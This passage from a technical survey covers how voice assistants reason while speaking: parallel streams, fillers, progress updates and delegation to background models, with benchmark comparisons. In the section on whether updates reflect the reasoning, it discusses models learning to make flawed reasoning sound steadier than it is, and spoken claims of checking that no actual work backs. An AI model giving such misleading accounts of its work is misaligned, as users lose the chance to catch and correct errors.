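Smaller models are worse at judging when to pause. Yakushev and colleagues found that on MATH-500, in 31 percent of cases, the writer in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a wrong answer before the thinker had reasoned enough. In another 6 percent, it waited so long that it never answered. Premature answers fell to 2 percent with 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers found none in models with four billion or more.

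Those counts seem to leave out part of the problem. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent in parallel, compared with 87 percent with full reasoning and 75 percent with none. It almost never paused, so its reply had little reasoning to draw on. The eight-billion-parameter model matched full reasoning on MATH-500, at 91 percent, with only 6.4 seconds of silence. On ZebraLogic, however, it never paused and scored 26 percent, the same as without reasoning. With full reasoning, it scored 85 percent. A developer would have to test the yes/no question on each kind of task as well as each model.

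For a phone or laptop, compressing a larger model may work better than using a very small one. The eight-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter, scored 88.0 percent on MATH-500 when reasoning and speaking in parallel, and 88.6 percent with full reasoning.

### Information that arrives midway

According to Vercel, GPT-Realtime-2 discards its chain of thought if the user adds something while it is reasoning. AsyncReasoning can instead insert the new words and continue. To test this, Yakushev and colleagues had GPT-5 split each MATH-500 problem into two parts. The first part left something out or contained a mistake, and the second supplied the missing information or the correction. Given only the first part, models solved less than 5 percent of the problems.

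When the second part of the problem arrived early, accuracy was close to that of a model given the whole problem from the start, but it dropped as the second part arrived later. The drop was larger on a set of 103 maths conversations that revealed each problem in about five or six pieces.

The most reliable approach was to copy the new words into all three memory blocks. Leaving them out of the request block sharply reduced accuracy, and replacing them in the other blocks with a short notice that the user had added something worked poorly. The tests used text inputs and did not measure whether the assistant corrected what it had already said aloud. The system also does not handle additions that arrive after the reply has ended.

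### Separate models for formulation and articulation

*Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a spoken language model, Step-Audio 2. The formulation model writes the chain of thought without interruption, and the articulation model produces the reply. After every 80 reasoning tokens, the articulation model receives all the reasoning so far and its own earlier words, then adds 20 text tokens and 80 audio tokens to the reply.

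The articulation model's input resembles an ordinary chain of thought followed by an ordinary reply, except that the chain may be incomplete. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples in which they deleted some of the reasoning but kept the correct reply. The model starts its reply after the first 80 reasoning tokens in the "think-first" version and immediately in the "speak-first" version.

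In one speak-first example, Robin's hair is 16 inches long, he cuts off 11 inches, and it grows by 12. The articulation model began by restating the first two facts. By the time it reached "5 plus 12 equals", the formulation model had computed the answer, 17.

The table compares both versions with two others built on the same model. The maths columns come from Spoken-MQA, and the last column shows the average score on the harder English tasks in URO-Bench, a collection of conversation tests.

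| Version | Reasoning tokens before the reply | All maths | Long arithmetic | Multi-step problems | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 70.6% | 34.1% | 67.8% | 65.1 |
| Think-before-speaking | 762 | 93.0% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 83.3 |
| Think-first | 80 | 93.9% | 84.9% | 94.6% | 85.0 |
| Speak-first | 0 | 92.8% | 71.7% | 94.5% | 74.8 |

At 80 tokens per second, the think-first version would start after one second and the think-before-speaking version after 9.5 seconds. Wu and colleagues report delay only in tokens, so the real times may differ. Starting early barely hurt performance on multi-step word problems, where the opening words usually restate the question. It hurt performance much more on long arithmetic, where the reply may have to start with the result, and on conversation.

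The gain over direct answering is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the original Step-Audio 2, which can also reason before it speaks, scored 88.8 percent on the same maths questions. The comparison with interleaving is even weaker. Mini-Omni-Reasoner, which interleaves, scored 24 points lower than the speak-first version, but its starting model also scored 25 points lower than Step-Audio 2. That gap could account for the whole difference. Interleaving can also come close to full reasoning, as it did in Dual-Reasoner.

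Mind-Paced Speaking releases another 100 reply tokens for each segment of 80 reasoning tokens, whether the question is easy or hard, without checking that the reasoning so far is sufficient. With an average chain of 762 tokens, the speak-first version would produce about 200 text tokens before it had the whole chain, so a short reply could end before the reasoning did.

### Adapting to the processor

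A fixed ratio of reasoning to speech also ties a model to one speed. *RUBATO* (Shih, Peng et al., 2026) addresses this in a full-duplex model that processes sound in 80-millisecond frames and writes reasoning tokens between them. How many tokens fit into a frame depends on the processor. The paper estimates that, for this model, about 2 fit on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, 8 or 9 on an A100, and 47 on the newer B200.

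Earlier models of this kind number all their tokens in one sequence. When a faster processor fits more reasoning between two audio frames, the frames' position numbers move further apart, even though the frames are still 80 milliseconds apart. RUBATO numbers the reasoning separately from the sound, so the spacing between frames stays constant. Shih and colleagues trained it only on two extremes, with either one reasoning token per frame or the whole chain within a single frame.

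On spoken GSM8K problems, the best version of RUBATO scored 49.3 percent with one reasoning token per frame and answered after 17.4 seconds. With eight tokens per frame, a speed absent from its training data, it scored 49.8 percent and answered after 4.8 seconds. A model with a single numbering scored 12.6 percent at that speed. RUBATO can also reason about one question while the user asks another, and it answered 40 to 45 percent of these second questions correctly at the speeds it had not trained on.

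Faster hardware lets the model answer sooner without retraining. On slower hardware, the model keeps talking until the answer is ready, so the time to first response stays the same but the user waits longer for anything useful.

### Parallel streams and fixed alternation

The main advantage of parallel streams is that speech no longer slows the reasoning. In the ferry example, the thinker could finish its 400-token chain in five seconds, and the writer could give the answer as soon as its current phrase ended. STITCH-S, which alternates at the same generation speed, needs about eight seconds. A writer that can pause also does not need to pad its reply while the thinker finishes.

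Parallel generation also lowers the token generation speed needed for smooth playback. If the audio tokens in Mind-Paced Speaking last as long as those in Dual-Reasoner, 100 reply tokens give 3.2 seconds of speech. A single stream would have to generate 180 tokens in that time, or 56 per second. With two streams, 31 per second is enough.

These gains depend on spare computing capacity. Su and colleagues argue that extra streams add little overhead even when a processor handles several requests at once, but Yakushev and colleagues say their implementation is efficient only for small numbers of simultaneous requests and would need further work to handle more. Mind-Paced Speaking also requires extra computation because it puts new thoughts before the words already spoken, so the articulation model must process those words again. AsyncReasoning avoids this reprocessing but needs direct control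 of the model's memory, which the standard interfaces to commercial models do not offer.

Total computing can still fall if the model reasons less. On MATH-500, the largest Qwen3 model took 152 processor-hours with parallel streams and reached 96 percent accuracy. It took 510 processor-hours with full reasoning and reached 97 percent, and 139 with no reasoning and reached 93 percent.

For the user, the main drawback is silence mid-reply. A caller who has heard half a sentence may think that the line has dropped or that the assistant has finished. On a device with a screen, text can fill the gap. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps writing visible notes, code or tables while it listens and speaks. On a telephone, the assistant's only alternative to silence is to say something about its progress, as the system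 in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* does.

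## Fillers and spoken progress reports

An assistant can also keep its full chain of thought and speak during the wait. The simplest systems say a fixed phrase such as "let me check", while more elaborate ones report on the reasoning as it happens. This can remove nearly all of the silence, but it seldom makes the answer arrive sooner and can delay it.

### Fixed fillers

A fixed filler leaves most of a five-second wait silent, but it does at least tell users that the assistant has heard them.

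In their virtual reality experiment, Maslych and colleagues also tested ways of filling the delay. In a third of the conversations, the character struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see". In another third, a loading icon turned above the character's head while a processing sound played. The spoken fillers improved ratings of response speed at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds. Participants rated how quickly the character began to respond "meaningfully", a word the researchers included so that the filler itself would not count. But the spoken fillers did not significantly improve ratings of engagement or competence, or make participants more willing to talk to the character again. The icon and sound had no significant effect on any rating.

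Participants still liked the spoken fillers. Of the 54, 35 ranked them first for future applications, 12 chose the icon and sound, and 7 chose nothing. The result may not fully apply to telephone calls, because the words always came with a gesture. When asked which of the two helped more, 16 participants chose the gesture, 14 chose the words, and 24 saw no difference.

A filler's wording may matter too. Earlier studies reviewed by Maslych and colleagues found that a simple "uh" can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while fuller phrases such as "let me think" avoid this. Maslych and colleagues also warn that people may scrutinise a human-like assistant less, so they suggest a neutral signal or no filler where accuracy matters more than being liked.

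### Preambles in GPT-Realtime-2

OpenAI uses the word "preamble" for a short phrase that GPT-Realtime-2 says before its main response. The model can also narrate its tool use with phrases such as "checking your calendar". The launch announcement says developers can enable preambles, but OpenAI's prompting guide says the model produces them by default.

The guide recommends a preamble of one short sentence that names the action, such as "I'll check that order now", just before the reasoning or the tool call, and no preamble if the answer is ready at once. It advises against "Let me think" and warns that badly used preambles make the wait feel longer. Microsoft, which also offers the model, gives "Let me think about that" as an example of a preamble that can make the wait feel shorter. Neither company's guidance includes measurements that would show which advice is right.

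GPT-Realtime-2 labels each part of its output as either commentary or the final answer, so a benchmark could time the two separately. That would show whether preambles explain the fall in the model's time to first audio on Big Bench Audio.

A preamble comes before the reasoning, so it cannot contain any of the results. It may also lead the caller to reply, and a polite "okay, thanks" could make GPT-Realtime-2 restart its reasoning.

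A single filler phrase is also too short to cover a long wait. ConvFill, which pairs a small conversational model with a larger reasoning model, produces more filler as the wait grows. Participants in its user study rated its latency best among the systems they tried.

### Progress reports from a second model

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, a paper that researchers at Meta released in September 2026, describes a system that gives the user spoken progress updates while it reasons. Its thinker, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, generates the chain of thought, and a 0.5-billion-parameter language model writes the one-sentence updates. A single talker voices both the updates and the answer, so the user hears one voice throughout.

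The thinker controls the small model with a trigger token. The system forces the first trigger as soon as the user's question ends, before any reasoning, so the first update can only acknowledge or restate the question. The thinker then writes further triggers at points where it has reached a preliminary conclusion. For each later update, the small model receives the question, its own previous updates and the thinker's internal numerical states for the reasoning so far, while the thinker continues reasoning. Before the thinker writes the answer, the system adds the spoken updates to the thinker's context so that the answer follows on from what the user has heard.

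Speech and reasoning rarely finish together, so a balancing rule handles the two ways in which they can get out of step:

- If an update finishes playing while the thinker is still reasoning, the system starts another. It uses the most recent trigger that has not yet produced an update or, failing that, the latest finished paragraph of reasoning.
- If the reasoning finishes first, the system cancels all updates that it has not yet begun to voice. It lets the current sentence end and then generates the answer.

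The training data came from about 200,000 of Meta's own dialogues. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote a chain of thought for each suitable question, chose the trigger points and wrote the updates. It also reworded the original answers so they followed naturally from the updates.

### Less silence and a later answer

The researchers compared this system with two others they trained from the same starting model. The table shows the results on Spoken-MQA at 40 tokens per second. The last column shows how long an update kept playing after the reasoning finished.

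| Version | One-step problems | Multi-step problems | Average | Silence during reasoning | Delay added by updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 86.0% | 63.0% | 74.5% | None | None |
| Think-before-speaking | 91.3% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 12.82 s | None |
| Updates without the balancing rule | 90.7% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 1.03 s | 19.92 s |
| Updates with the balancing rule | 91.6% | 83.6% | 87.6% | 0.36 s | 4.34 s |

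The updates removed 97 percent of the silence and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and by two points on the multi-step problems. On two sets of factual questions, spoken answers averaged 39.5 percent with updates, 39.8 percent with think-before-speaking and 34.1 percent without reasoning.

Without the balancing rule, the system voiced updates for almost 20 seconds after it could have started answering. Even with the rule, the user waits an extra 4.34 seconds. The table below estimates the effect on time to answer at three speeds. The estimates assume a chain of thought of about 510 tokens in both versions and exclude the time needed to produce the answer.

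| Generation speed | Answer begins, think-before-speaking | Delay added by updates | Answer begins, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s | 12.8 s | 4.3 s | 17.2 s |
| 80 tokens/s | 6.4 s | 4.2 s | 10.6 s |
| 160 tokens/s | 3.2 s | 5.7 s | 8.9 s |

Faster hardware shortens the reasoning but not the time it takes to play a spoken sentence. At 160 tokens per second, the user waits nearly three times as long for the answer from a model that speaks while reasoning as from one that reasons silently.

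Much of this delay seems avoidable. The instructions for writing the training updates limit each one to ten words, which would take four seconds to say at 150 words per minute. If the trained model kept to that limit, an update could not overrun by more than four seconds on average. In the paper's main example, about goldfish and stray cats, the first update begins "Okay, I need to figure out how many fish disappeared" and then repeats every number in the problem. It is 27 words long, or about 11 seconds. The reasoning finished during that sentence, so the system cancelled the other two updates.

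Short updates would still sometimes overrun, because the rule does not predict how much reasoning is left. In the ferry example, a four-second update would end one second before the reasoning did. The system would then begin another four-second update, and the answer would come after eight seconds instead of five. A system that could cut an update short at a natural pause would lose less time.

In a blind test on 50 multi-step problems, three annotators per problem compared recordings of the system giving spoken updates with recordings that were silent until the answer. They preferred the version with updates in 85.3 percent of judgments and found it more responsive in 99.3 percent. They rated its naturalness 4.01 out of 5.

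The test did not include a version with generic fillers, so the preference may show only that people dislike long silences. An occasional "still working on it" might have done as well and would have been quicker to say. The paper leaves that comparison to future work, along with tests in live conversation. Annotators who listen to recordings don't need the answer, so they may mind the extra four seconds less than a user in a hurry would.

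### Turning unfinished reasoning into the reply

The updates in Meta's system are added to the answer, whereas *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the reply itself out of the unfinished reasoning. In this cascaded system, one language model writes a chain of thought and a second model, ReVerT, turns it into sentences that are easy to follow by ear. The raw chain of thought would be tiring to listen to. On GSM8K, the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 154 words and contained 67 characters that cannot be read aloud. ReVerT's replies averaged 44 words and almost never contained such characters.

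ReVerT reads the reasoning in segments, which end at line breaks, while the first model continues writing. After each segment, it generates a single token that means either "keep reading" or "start speaking". After a "start speaking" token, it summarises the steps it has not yet covered, sends the summary to the speech synthesiser and returns to reading. To train ReVerT, Woo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini solve about 11,500 questions step by step and condense each solution into a few spoken sentences. GPT-4.1 mini then placed each sentence directly after the reasoning it summarised.

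The table compares ReVerT with three alternatives, all using Qwen2.5-7B for the reasoning. SciBench contains university-level science problems, which ReVerT was not trained on. The times combine the median wait before the first sentence with the median time to write it, and exclude speech synthesis.

| Method | GSM8K | SciBench | First sentence ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole chain of thought aloud | 92.7% | 50.7% | 0.6 s |
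| Train the model to give short spoken answers | 68.7% | 22.0% | 0.5 s |
| Finish reasoning, then summarise | 93.2% | 47.4% | 8.5 s |
| ReVerT | 92.7% | 47.3% | 3.2 s |

ReVerT has its first sentence ready 5.3 seconds sooner than the version that finishes reasoning first, with almost the same accuracy. That sentence is part of the reply, so the user may also get the answer sooner. At 150 words per minute, both versions speak for about 17 seconds, so ReVerT would finish about five seconds earlier if it never had to pause for more reasoning. Woo and colleagues timed only the first sentence, so the length of any later pauses is unknown.

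Three people rated each of 60 spoken replies. On GSM8K, they found ReVerT's replies harder to understand than those written after the reasoning was complete (4.23 against 4.55 out of 5). Overall quality ratings differed by at most 0.15 points on any of the three datasets. Woo and colleagues suggest covering the remaining wait with "Let me think", but they did not test this. Their system handles only single questions, not conversations.

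### Interrupting the narration

*AsyncVoice Agent* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that narrates the work of a separate reasoning program and lets the user interrupt. The program plans a trip, researches a topic or solves a maths problem, and sends notes as it works. GPT-4o explains these notes aloud and answers questions about them. When the user starts to speak, the system detects it within 100 ms, stops the narration, clears any audio waiting to play and listens.

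Lin and colleagues compared this with a version that explained the reasoning only after it was complete, and with GPT-4o working alone. They used 100 requests per task. The scores, out of 100, combine automatic checks with judgments by GPT-4o itself.

| Task | Score, complete reasoning first | Score, GPT-4o alone | Score, live narration | First audio, complete reasoning first | First audio, live narration |
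|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 96.4 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 9.48 s | 0.015 s |
| Travel planning | 96.4 | 96.7 | 91.8 | 26.91 s | 0.015 s |
| Research | 81.8 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 27.18 s | 0.014 s |

The live version scored two to five points lower than the version that waited. Lin and colleagues attribute this to token limits and to a reasoning format designed for explanation. On travel planning, the live version also scored lower than GPT-4o alone.

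A time to first audio of 15 ms is too short for GPT-4o to write an explanation of any reasoning and for a synthesiser to begin voicing it. The first sound may therefore be a prepared phrase, or timing may start later than it does for the other two systems. The results do not include the time to the first informative sentence or to the answer.

Interruptions also cannot redirect the reasoning, because information flows only from the reasoning program to the voice. The abstract nevertheless describes users as able to steer the reasoning at any time. If a traveller hears that the planner has found eight hotels in Paris and says that she meant Paris, Texas, GPT-4o can acknowledge the correction, but the planner continues to search in France. Lin and colleagues leave passing such feedback to the reasoning program for future work.

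### Updates that turn out to be wrong

A progress report can state a conclusion that the reasoning later rejects, and reports with more content carry more risk. Preambles that only name an action largely avoid this problem, although "Sure, I'll look that up" may seem to accept a request that the assistant should refuse.

The tests of ReVerT provide little evidence about this risk. Woo and colleagues generated its reasoning by prompting ordinary models to work step by step, and most of the GSM8K solutions proceed without backtracking. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 often try an approach, find a mistake and go back. By then, ReVerT might already have summarised the mistake aloud.

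In Meta's system, the answer depends partly on the spoken updates. This should reduce contradictions, but it could also lead the thinker to stick to a mistaken update to stay consistent. That may partly explain the two-point loss on multi-step problems, or the loss may be due to chance. The researchers found the updates "generally consistent" with the answers but did not count contradictions.

One reply to this objection is that a user who hears a mistake early can correct it. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* illustrates this with a problem about a leaking rowing boat. The user says that the shore is 64 seconds away. The thinker concludes that the user meant 64 feet, and the assistant says so aloud. The user objects, and the assistant recalculates and gets the correct answer of 16 litres. A silent model would have finished reasoning and given a wrong answer, perhaps with no hint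 of where it went wrong.

However, the scene is a simulation. The system cannot detect interruptions, and the paper presents the example as a possible future use. The mistake in the example is also a misreading of the user's own words, which she is best placed to notice. A user who has asked for help with a calculation is less likely to catch an error in the arithmetic. When an interruption makes the model discard its chain of thought, as in GPT-Realtime-2, each correction also wastes the time already spent on reasoning.

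### Whether updates reflect the reasoning

An update may not describe the reasoning that led to the answer, even if nothing later contradicts it. Meta's system writes the first update before it has any reasoning to describe. A separate model writes the later updates, and it was trained on examples that do not always match the reasoning at that point.

The instructions for writing those examples limited DeepSeek-R1 to mentioning the reasoning up to the trigger, but they also included the final answer and prohibited contradicting it. The researchers had kept chains of thought that contained mistakes if later steps corrected them. If the reasoning was mistaken at the trigger point, DeepSeek-R1 therefore had a reason to leave the mistake out of the update. A model trained on such examples may learn to make the reasoning sound steadier than it is, which would also keep the user from correcting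 the mistake.

ReVerT's rephrasing seems to lose at least some correct answers. In Woo and colleagues' own results, with the same reasoning model, accuracy on SciBench was 50.7 percent when the system read out the full chain of thought, 47.3 percent with a three-billion-parameter ReVerT and 42.1 percent with a 0.5-billion-parameter version. This counts against their argument that any error must come from the reasoning model because ReVerT only rephrases. On GSM8K, the smallest version lost only about one point, so the risk appears to grow with the difficulty of the material.

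In the most direct measurement, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the narration with the reasoning text, and it gave an average consistency score of 4.73 out of 5. But GPT-4o had also written the narration, and a model may rate its own work too highly. A stricter test would be to plant a mistake in the reasoning and check whether the next update repeats it. Even a faithful summary may not fully explain the answer, because the chain of thought itself may leave out part of what determined it.

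Statements about actions are easier to check than statements about reasoning. If an assistant says "I'll check that order now", the operator's records show whether it looked up the order. However, OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that a spoken "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has started, because GPT-Live hands over a task by generating a separate marker. The guide tells developers to instruct the model explicitly to generate that marker, and to wait for the result before quoting a price or confirming a booking. A developer's program can also send GPT-Live progress updates to say aloud, so that what the caller hears depends on events the program has recorded.

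## Handing hard questions to a separate reasoning model

The progress updates in GPT-Live describe work done by a separate reasoning model, which runs in the background and returns the result. This is called delegation. It lets a developer choose one model for conversation and another for hard questions. But the two models must coordinate, and mistakes in the handover can make answers slower and less accurate.

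### From the question to the spoken answer

The live model, which talks to the user, decides when to delegate a task. GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and handing over a task is one of these choices.

The background model then needs enough context to identify the user's request. OpenAI offers developers two ways to arrange this. In the managed version, GPT-Live supplies the context of the conversation to an OpenAI model. In client delegation, the developer's own program can run any model or service, but the signal it receives contains only a time and some identifiers, with no description of the task. Pipecat therefore sends the background model the transcript since the previous delegation, and the model infers the request from it.

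The reasoning model needs the earlier conversation because spoken requests are often fragments. "What about Thursday?" is unclear without the question that came before. The model also has to allow for transcription errors and for corrections the user makes later.

The live model can keep talking and listening while the background model works. In client delegation, the developer's program can send text for GPT-Live to paraphrase aloud, or silent information that GPT-Live can use if the user asks. Each message can hold up to 500 tokens, and the program can send several, so it can pass on the first useful finding before the others are ready.

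The user's wait for the answer is then roughly

time to answer = h + p + R / v + t + w

Here h is the time before the live model hands over, p is the time to route the request and read the context, and R / v is the reasoning time, as before. Tools add t, and w is the time until the live model reaches a suitable point to speak the result.

In the ferry example, the reasoning time, R / v, is five seconds. Suppose that handing over takes 0.4 seconds, routing and reading take 0.3, finishing the current phrase takes 0.5, and the model uses no tools. The answer then comes after 6.2 seconds, a second later than in the original example. If the background model runs on hardware that generates 200 tokens per second, the reasoning takes two seconds and the answer comes after 3.2. Delegation adds steps, so it brings the answer forward only if the background model reasons faster or needs fewer tokens.

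### Early systems and ConvFill

Christakopoulou and colleagues proposed the Talker-Reasoner design in 2024, which uses a fast model for conversation and a slower one for reasoning. Two later systems brought similar ideas to full-duplex voice models. KAME uses a larger language model to refine possible replies while the user is still speaking. MoshiRAG connects a voice model to systems that look up information, and can handle retrieval delays of up to two seconds.

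ConvFill, the system from the previous section that produces more filler as the wait grows, applies the Talker-Reasoner design to a cascade. In *Thinking While Speaking*, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2026) used talkers with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reasoner.

The system sends every transcribed turn to both models, the talker and the reasoner, at once, so the talker doesn't need to classify questions by difficulty. The reasoner returns short factual phrases, which the talker rewrites as conversation. If no phrase has arrived and no speech is queued, the system gives the talker a silence token, and the talker produces a filler suited to the conversation. If speech is still queued, the talker waits.

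The talker needed training examples whose fillers did not reveal information that had yet to arrive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the example conversations, but its fillers often hinted at later results. Srinivas and colleagues therefore regenerated each conversation until it passed automatic checks, one of which rejected any reply that mentioned a name before the user or the reasoner did. The final set contained 111,552 examples of fillers and 179,019 of replies based on the reasoner's phrases.

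On two sets of factual questions, the talkers scored between 0 and 6.3 percentage points below the reasoners that fed them. On SimpleQA, the harder set, they scored up to 63 points higher than the same small models working alone. However, the comparison with the reasoners leaves out the 7.4 points of accuracy that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost on SimpleQA when instructed to answer in short phrases. The talkers it fed scored an average of 9.8 points below Gemini without that instruction. Both sets test factual recall, so the results do not show how well a small talker would convey a long calculation.

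Srinivas and colleagues then had 18 people talk to ConvFill, to a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and to a small model. The table shows the time from the end of transcription until each part of ConvFill had its first full sentence ready, excluding speech synthesis. It also shows how many participants ranked each system first.

| Task | First sentence, talker | First sentence, reasoner | ConvFill ranked first | Frontier model ranked first |
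|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.54 s | 2.95 s | 8 | 10 |
| Questions about a database | 0.98 s | 4.85 s | 12 | 5 |
| Questions about an email inbox | 0.48 s | 7.24 s | 11 | 7 |

The talker's first sentence was usually a filler, so these times are a poor measure of how long an answer took. A user who asked about the inbox heard something in about half a second, but could not hear a result until the reasoner produced one, which took more than seven seconds on average. The frontier model working alone took about as long as the reasoner, so ConvFill removed silence but did not deliver the answer much sooner.

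Participants seemed to value this, up to a point. They rated ConvFill higher than the frontier model for latency (4.24 against 3.46 out of 5) but lower for naturalness (3.83 against 4.41). Satisfaction was almost identical. Only the preference for ConvFill on database questions was statistically clear. The preference was weaker on inbox questions, which had longer waits and more fillers (an average of 2.35 per turn, against 1.34 for database questions). Srinivas and colleagues suggest that fillers may help most during medium waits, and that too many may be worse than silence. With 18 participants, the difference between the two tasks could also be due to chance.

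Delegation also reduces how much the small model has to read. Working alone on the database questions, it took 3.8 seconds to produce its first sentence because it had to read all the retrieved text. As a talker, it read only the reasoner's short phrases.

### Conversation in 200-millisecond steps

Thinking Machines Lab announced TML-Interaction-Small in May 2026. With 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, it is far larger than ConvFill's talkers. According to the company's *Interaction Models*, its larger models are still too slow to converse in real time, which is one reason to give the hardest work to a background model.

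The live model works in what the company calls micro-turns. It takes in 200 ms of audio, video or text, generates 200 ms of output, and repeats. Silence and overlapping speech are part of the sequence the model processes, so it needs no separate turn detector. It can detect when a user hesitates or starts to correct herself, and it can speak while she is still speaking.

When a task needs more reasoning, the live model sends the background model the entire conversation instead of a self-contained question. The background model returns results piece by piece. The live model is meant to mention them when they fit what the user is doing, without abruptly changing the subject.

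On Big Bench Audio, TML-Interaction-Small answered 75.7 percent of the questions correctly by itself and 96.5 percent with the background model. The live model is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from adding the background model. That gain is close to what GPT-Realtime-2 gets from its own reasoning, so on this test, delegation can match a single model that reasons before it speaks.

The system also took an average of 0.40 seconds to respond on the turn-taking test FD-bench V1, less than any of the six rival models and settings that Thinking Machines Lab lists. But the 0.40 seconds and the 96.5 percent on Big Bench Audio come from different tests, and the company does not give a response time for the Big Bench Audio answers that needed the background model. A user who asks one of the harder puzzles might hear a first sound after 0.4 seconds and the solution several seconds later.

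Delegation put the system ahead on some measures but not all. With the background model on, it made the right tool calls in 68 percent of cases on FD-bench V3, where spoken requests require outside tools. That was ten percentage points more than GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest effort. Without the background model, it scored 43.4 percent on Audio MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over several turns, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored 48.5 percent at its highest effort.

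### GPT-Live's two paths

OpenAI brought delegation to a mass audience with GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026. GPT-Live sends audio between the user's device and the voice model on one path, and delegated tasks and tool calls on another. Uberti and Malkani explain that a slow tool can therefore delay its own result but cannot make the voice stutter.

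As a continuous conversation goes on, its record may outgrow the amount of text and audio the model can handle. The system then has to shorten the record, and the model must process the shortened version from the beginning. A turn-based system can mostly avoid this problem. GPT-Live prepares a second copy of the voice model with the shortened record while the first keeps talking, then switches to the second when it is ready.

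OpenAI uses similar preparation to shorten the wait for delegated answers. When a voice session starts, the server opens a session with the background model and has it process the initial context, so the model has already read part of what it needs when the user asks a hard question. The server keeps this session open for the rest of the call and sends later requests to the same place, where the system can reuse earlier processing. These steps reduce p in the formula above.

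Paying subscribers can partly control R by choosing Instant, Medium or High. At launch, Instant used GPT-5.5 Instant as the background model, while Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking at the matching reasoning effort. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, called only GPT-5.5 Instant.

Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can keep the exchange going for a short time but "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They therefore counted routing, reading, reasoning and tool calls as part of the latency budget, and adjusted reasoning effort and output length to get results back sooner. They do not say how long a delegated answer takes. *One model talks another one thinks* lists latency among the details that OpenAI did not disclose at launch.

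### Gains over Advanced Voice Mode

*One model talks another one thinks* reports large gains in accuracy. GPT-Live-1 at high effort scored 84.2 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2 percent and 0.7 percent.

Part of this improvement comes from using a much newer model rather than from delegation, because Advanced Voice Mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o (Willison, 2026). BrowseComp also rewards long searches with tools, which the background model can carry out while the conversation continues. OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, not with a version that had delegation switched off. The results for TML-Interaction-Small are better evidence of what delegation adds, though they come from an easier test.

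Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7 percent of comparisons and preferred GPT-Live-1 mini to it in 69.2 percent. They had matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the systems, judged turn-taking, interruptions and conversational flow, and gave an overall preference. The full-duplex design probably accounts for much of this result. GPT-Live-1 mini did nearly as well with only the fastest background model, which suggests that deep reasoning was not the main reason for the raters' preference.

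### Choosing the background model

Developers gained access to GPT-Live in September 2026 and can choose the background model. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna for routine tasks such as scheduling and GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems, and also allows models from other companies. The choice affects safety as well as speed and accuracy, because delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it.

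The published scores for GPT-Live depend on the background model paired with it. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live with Astra at medium effort ranked first on Tau3, a test of complete customer-service tasks. For a test of tool use in hesitant or self-correcting speech, OpenAI paired GPT-Live with Terra at low effort. A developer who picks one background model cannot assume that both results will apply.

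The voice layer costs $0.05 per minute of session time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, and the background model costs extra. A 30-second wait for an answer therefore adds 2.5 cents to the bill, on top of the charge for the reasoning.

A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). OpenAI opened it to developers on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). OpenAI says the new version recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. Both improvements could help delegation, since a background model cannot find an order if the voice model misheard the order number.

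Developers can shorten the wait in several other ways. OpenAI advises them to use the lowest reasoning effort that does the task reliably, to run independent lookups at the same time, and to return only the facts the voice model needs. Some models also have a faster processing tier. A program can also start a lookup from a partial transcript, before the voice model hands anything over. If a caller says she needs a dentist on Thursday, the program can check Thursday's appointments while she describes her toothache. It must discard the result if she then changes the day.

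When the background model is fast, the spoken acknowledgement can delay the answer. In client delegation, GPT-Live automatically says something brief after handing over a question, and an answer that arrives while it is speaking has to wait. A developer can postpone the acknowledgement, by 800 ms in OpenAI's example, and cancel it with a silent update. Srinivas and colleagues similarly suggest that a future version of ConvFill could predict how long the reasoner will take, skip the filler for short waits and leave deliberate pauses in long ones.

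### Hard questions that the live model keeps

A live model that decides when to delegate has to identify questions that are too hard for it. This is difficult because it has to do so without the reasoning model, which is better able to assess them. Some questions also sound easier than they are. "Can I take this with my other tablets?" is as short as a question about opening hours, but answering it may require checking for drug interactions.

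The cost depends on the gap between the two models. If the live model wrongly keeps a share m of the hard questions, then

overall accuracy = (1 − m) × background accuracy + m × live accuracy

If the voice model answered one in ten hard questions itself instead of handing it off, accuracy would fall by about two points, based on the Big Bench Audio scores of 96.5 and 75.7 percent. On VERA's competition mathematics, where the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime was far wider, it would fall by almost seven points.

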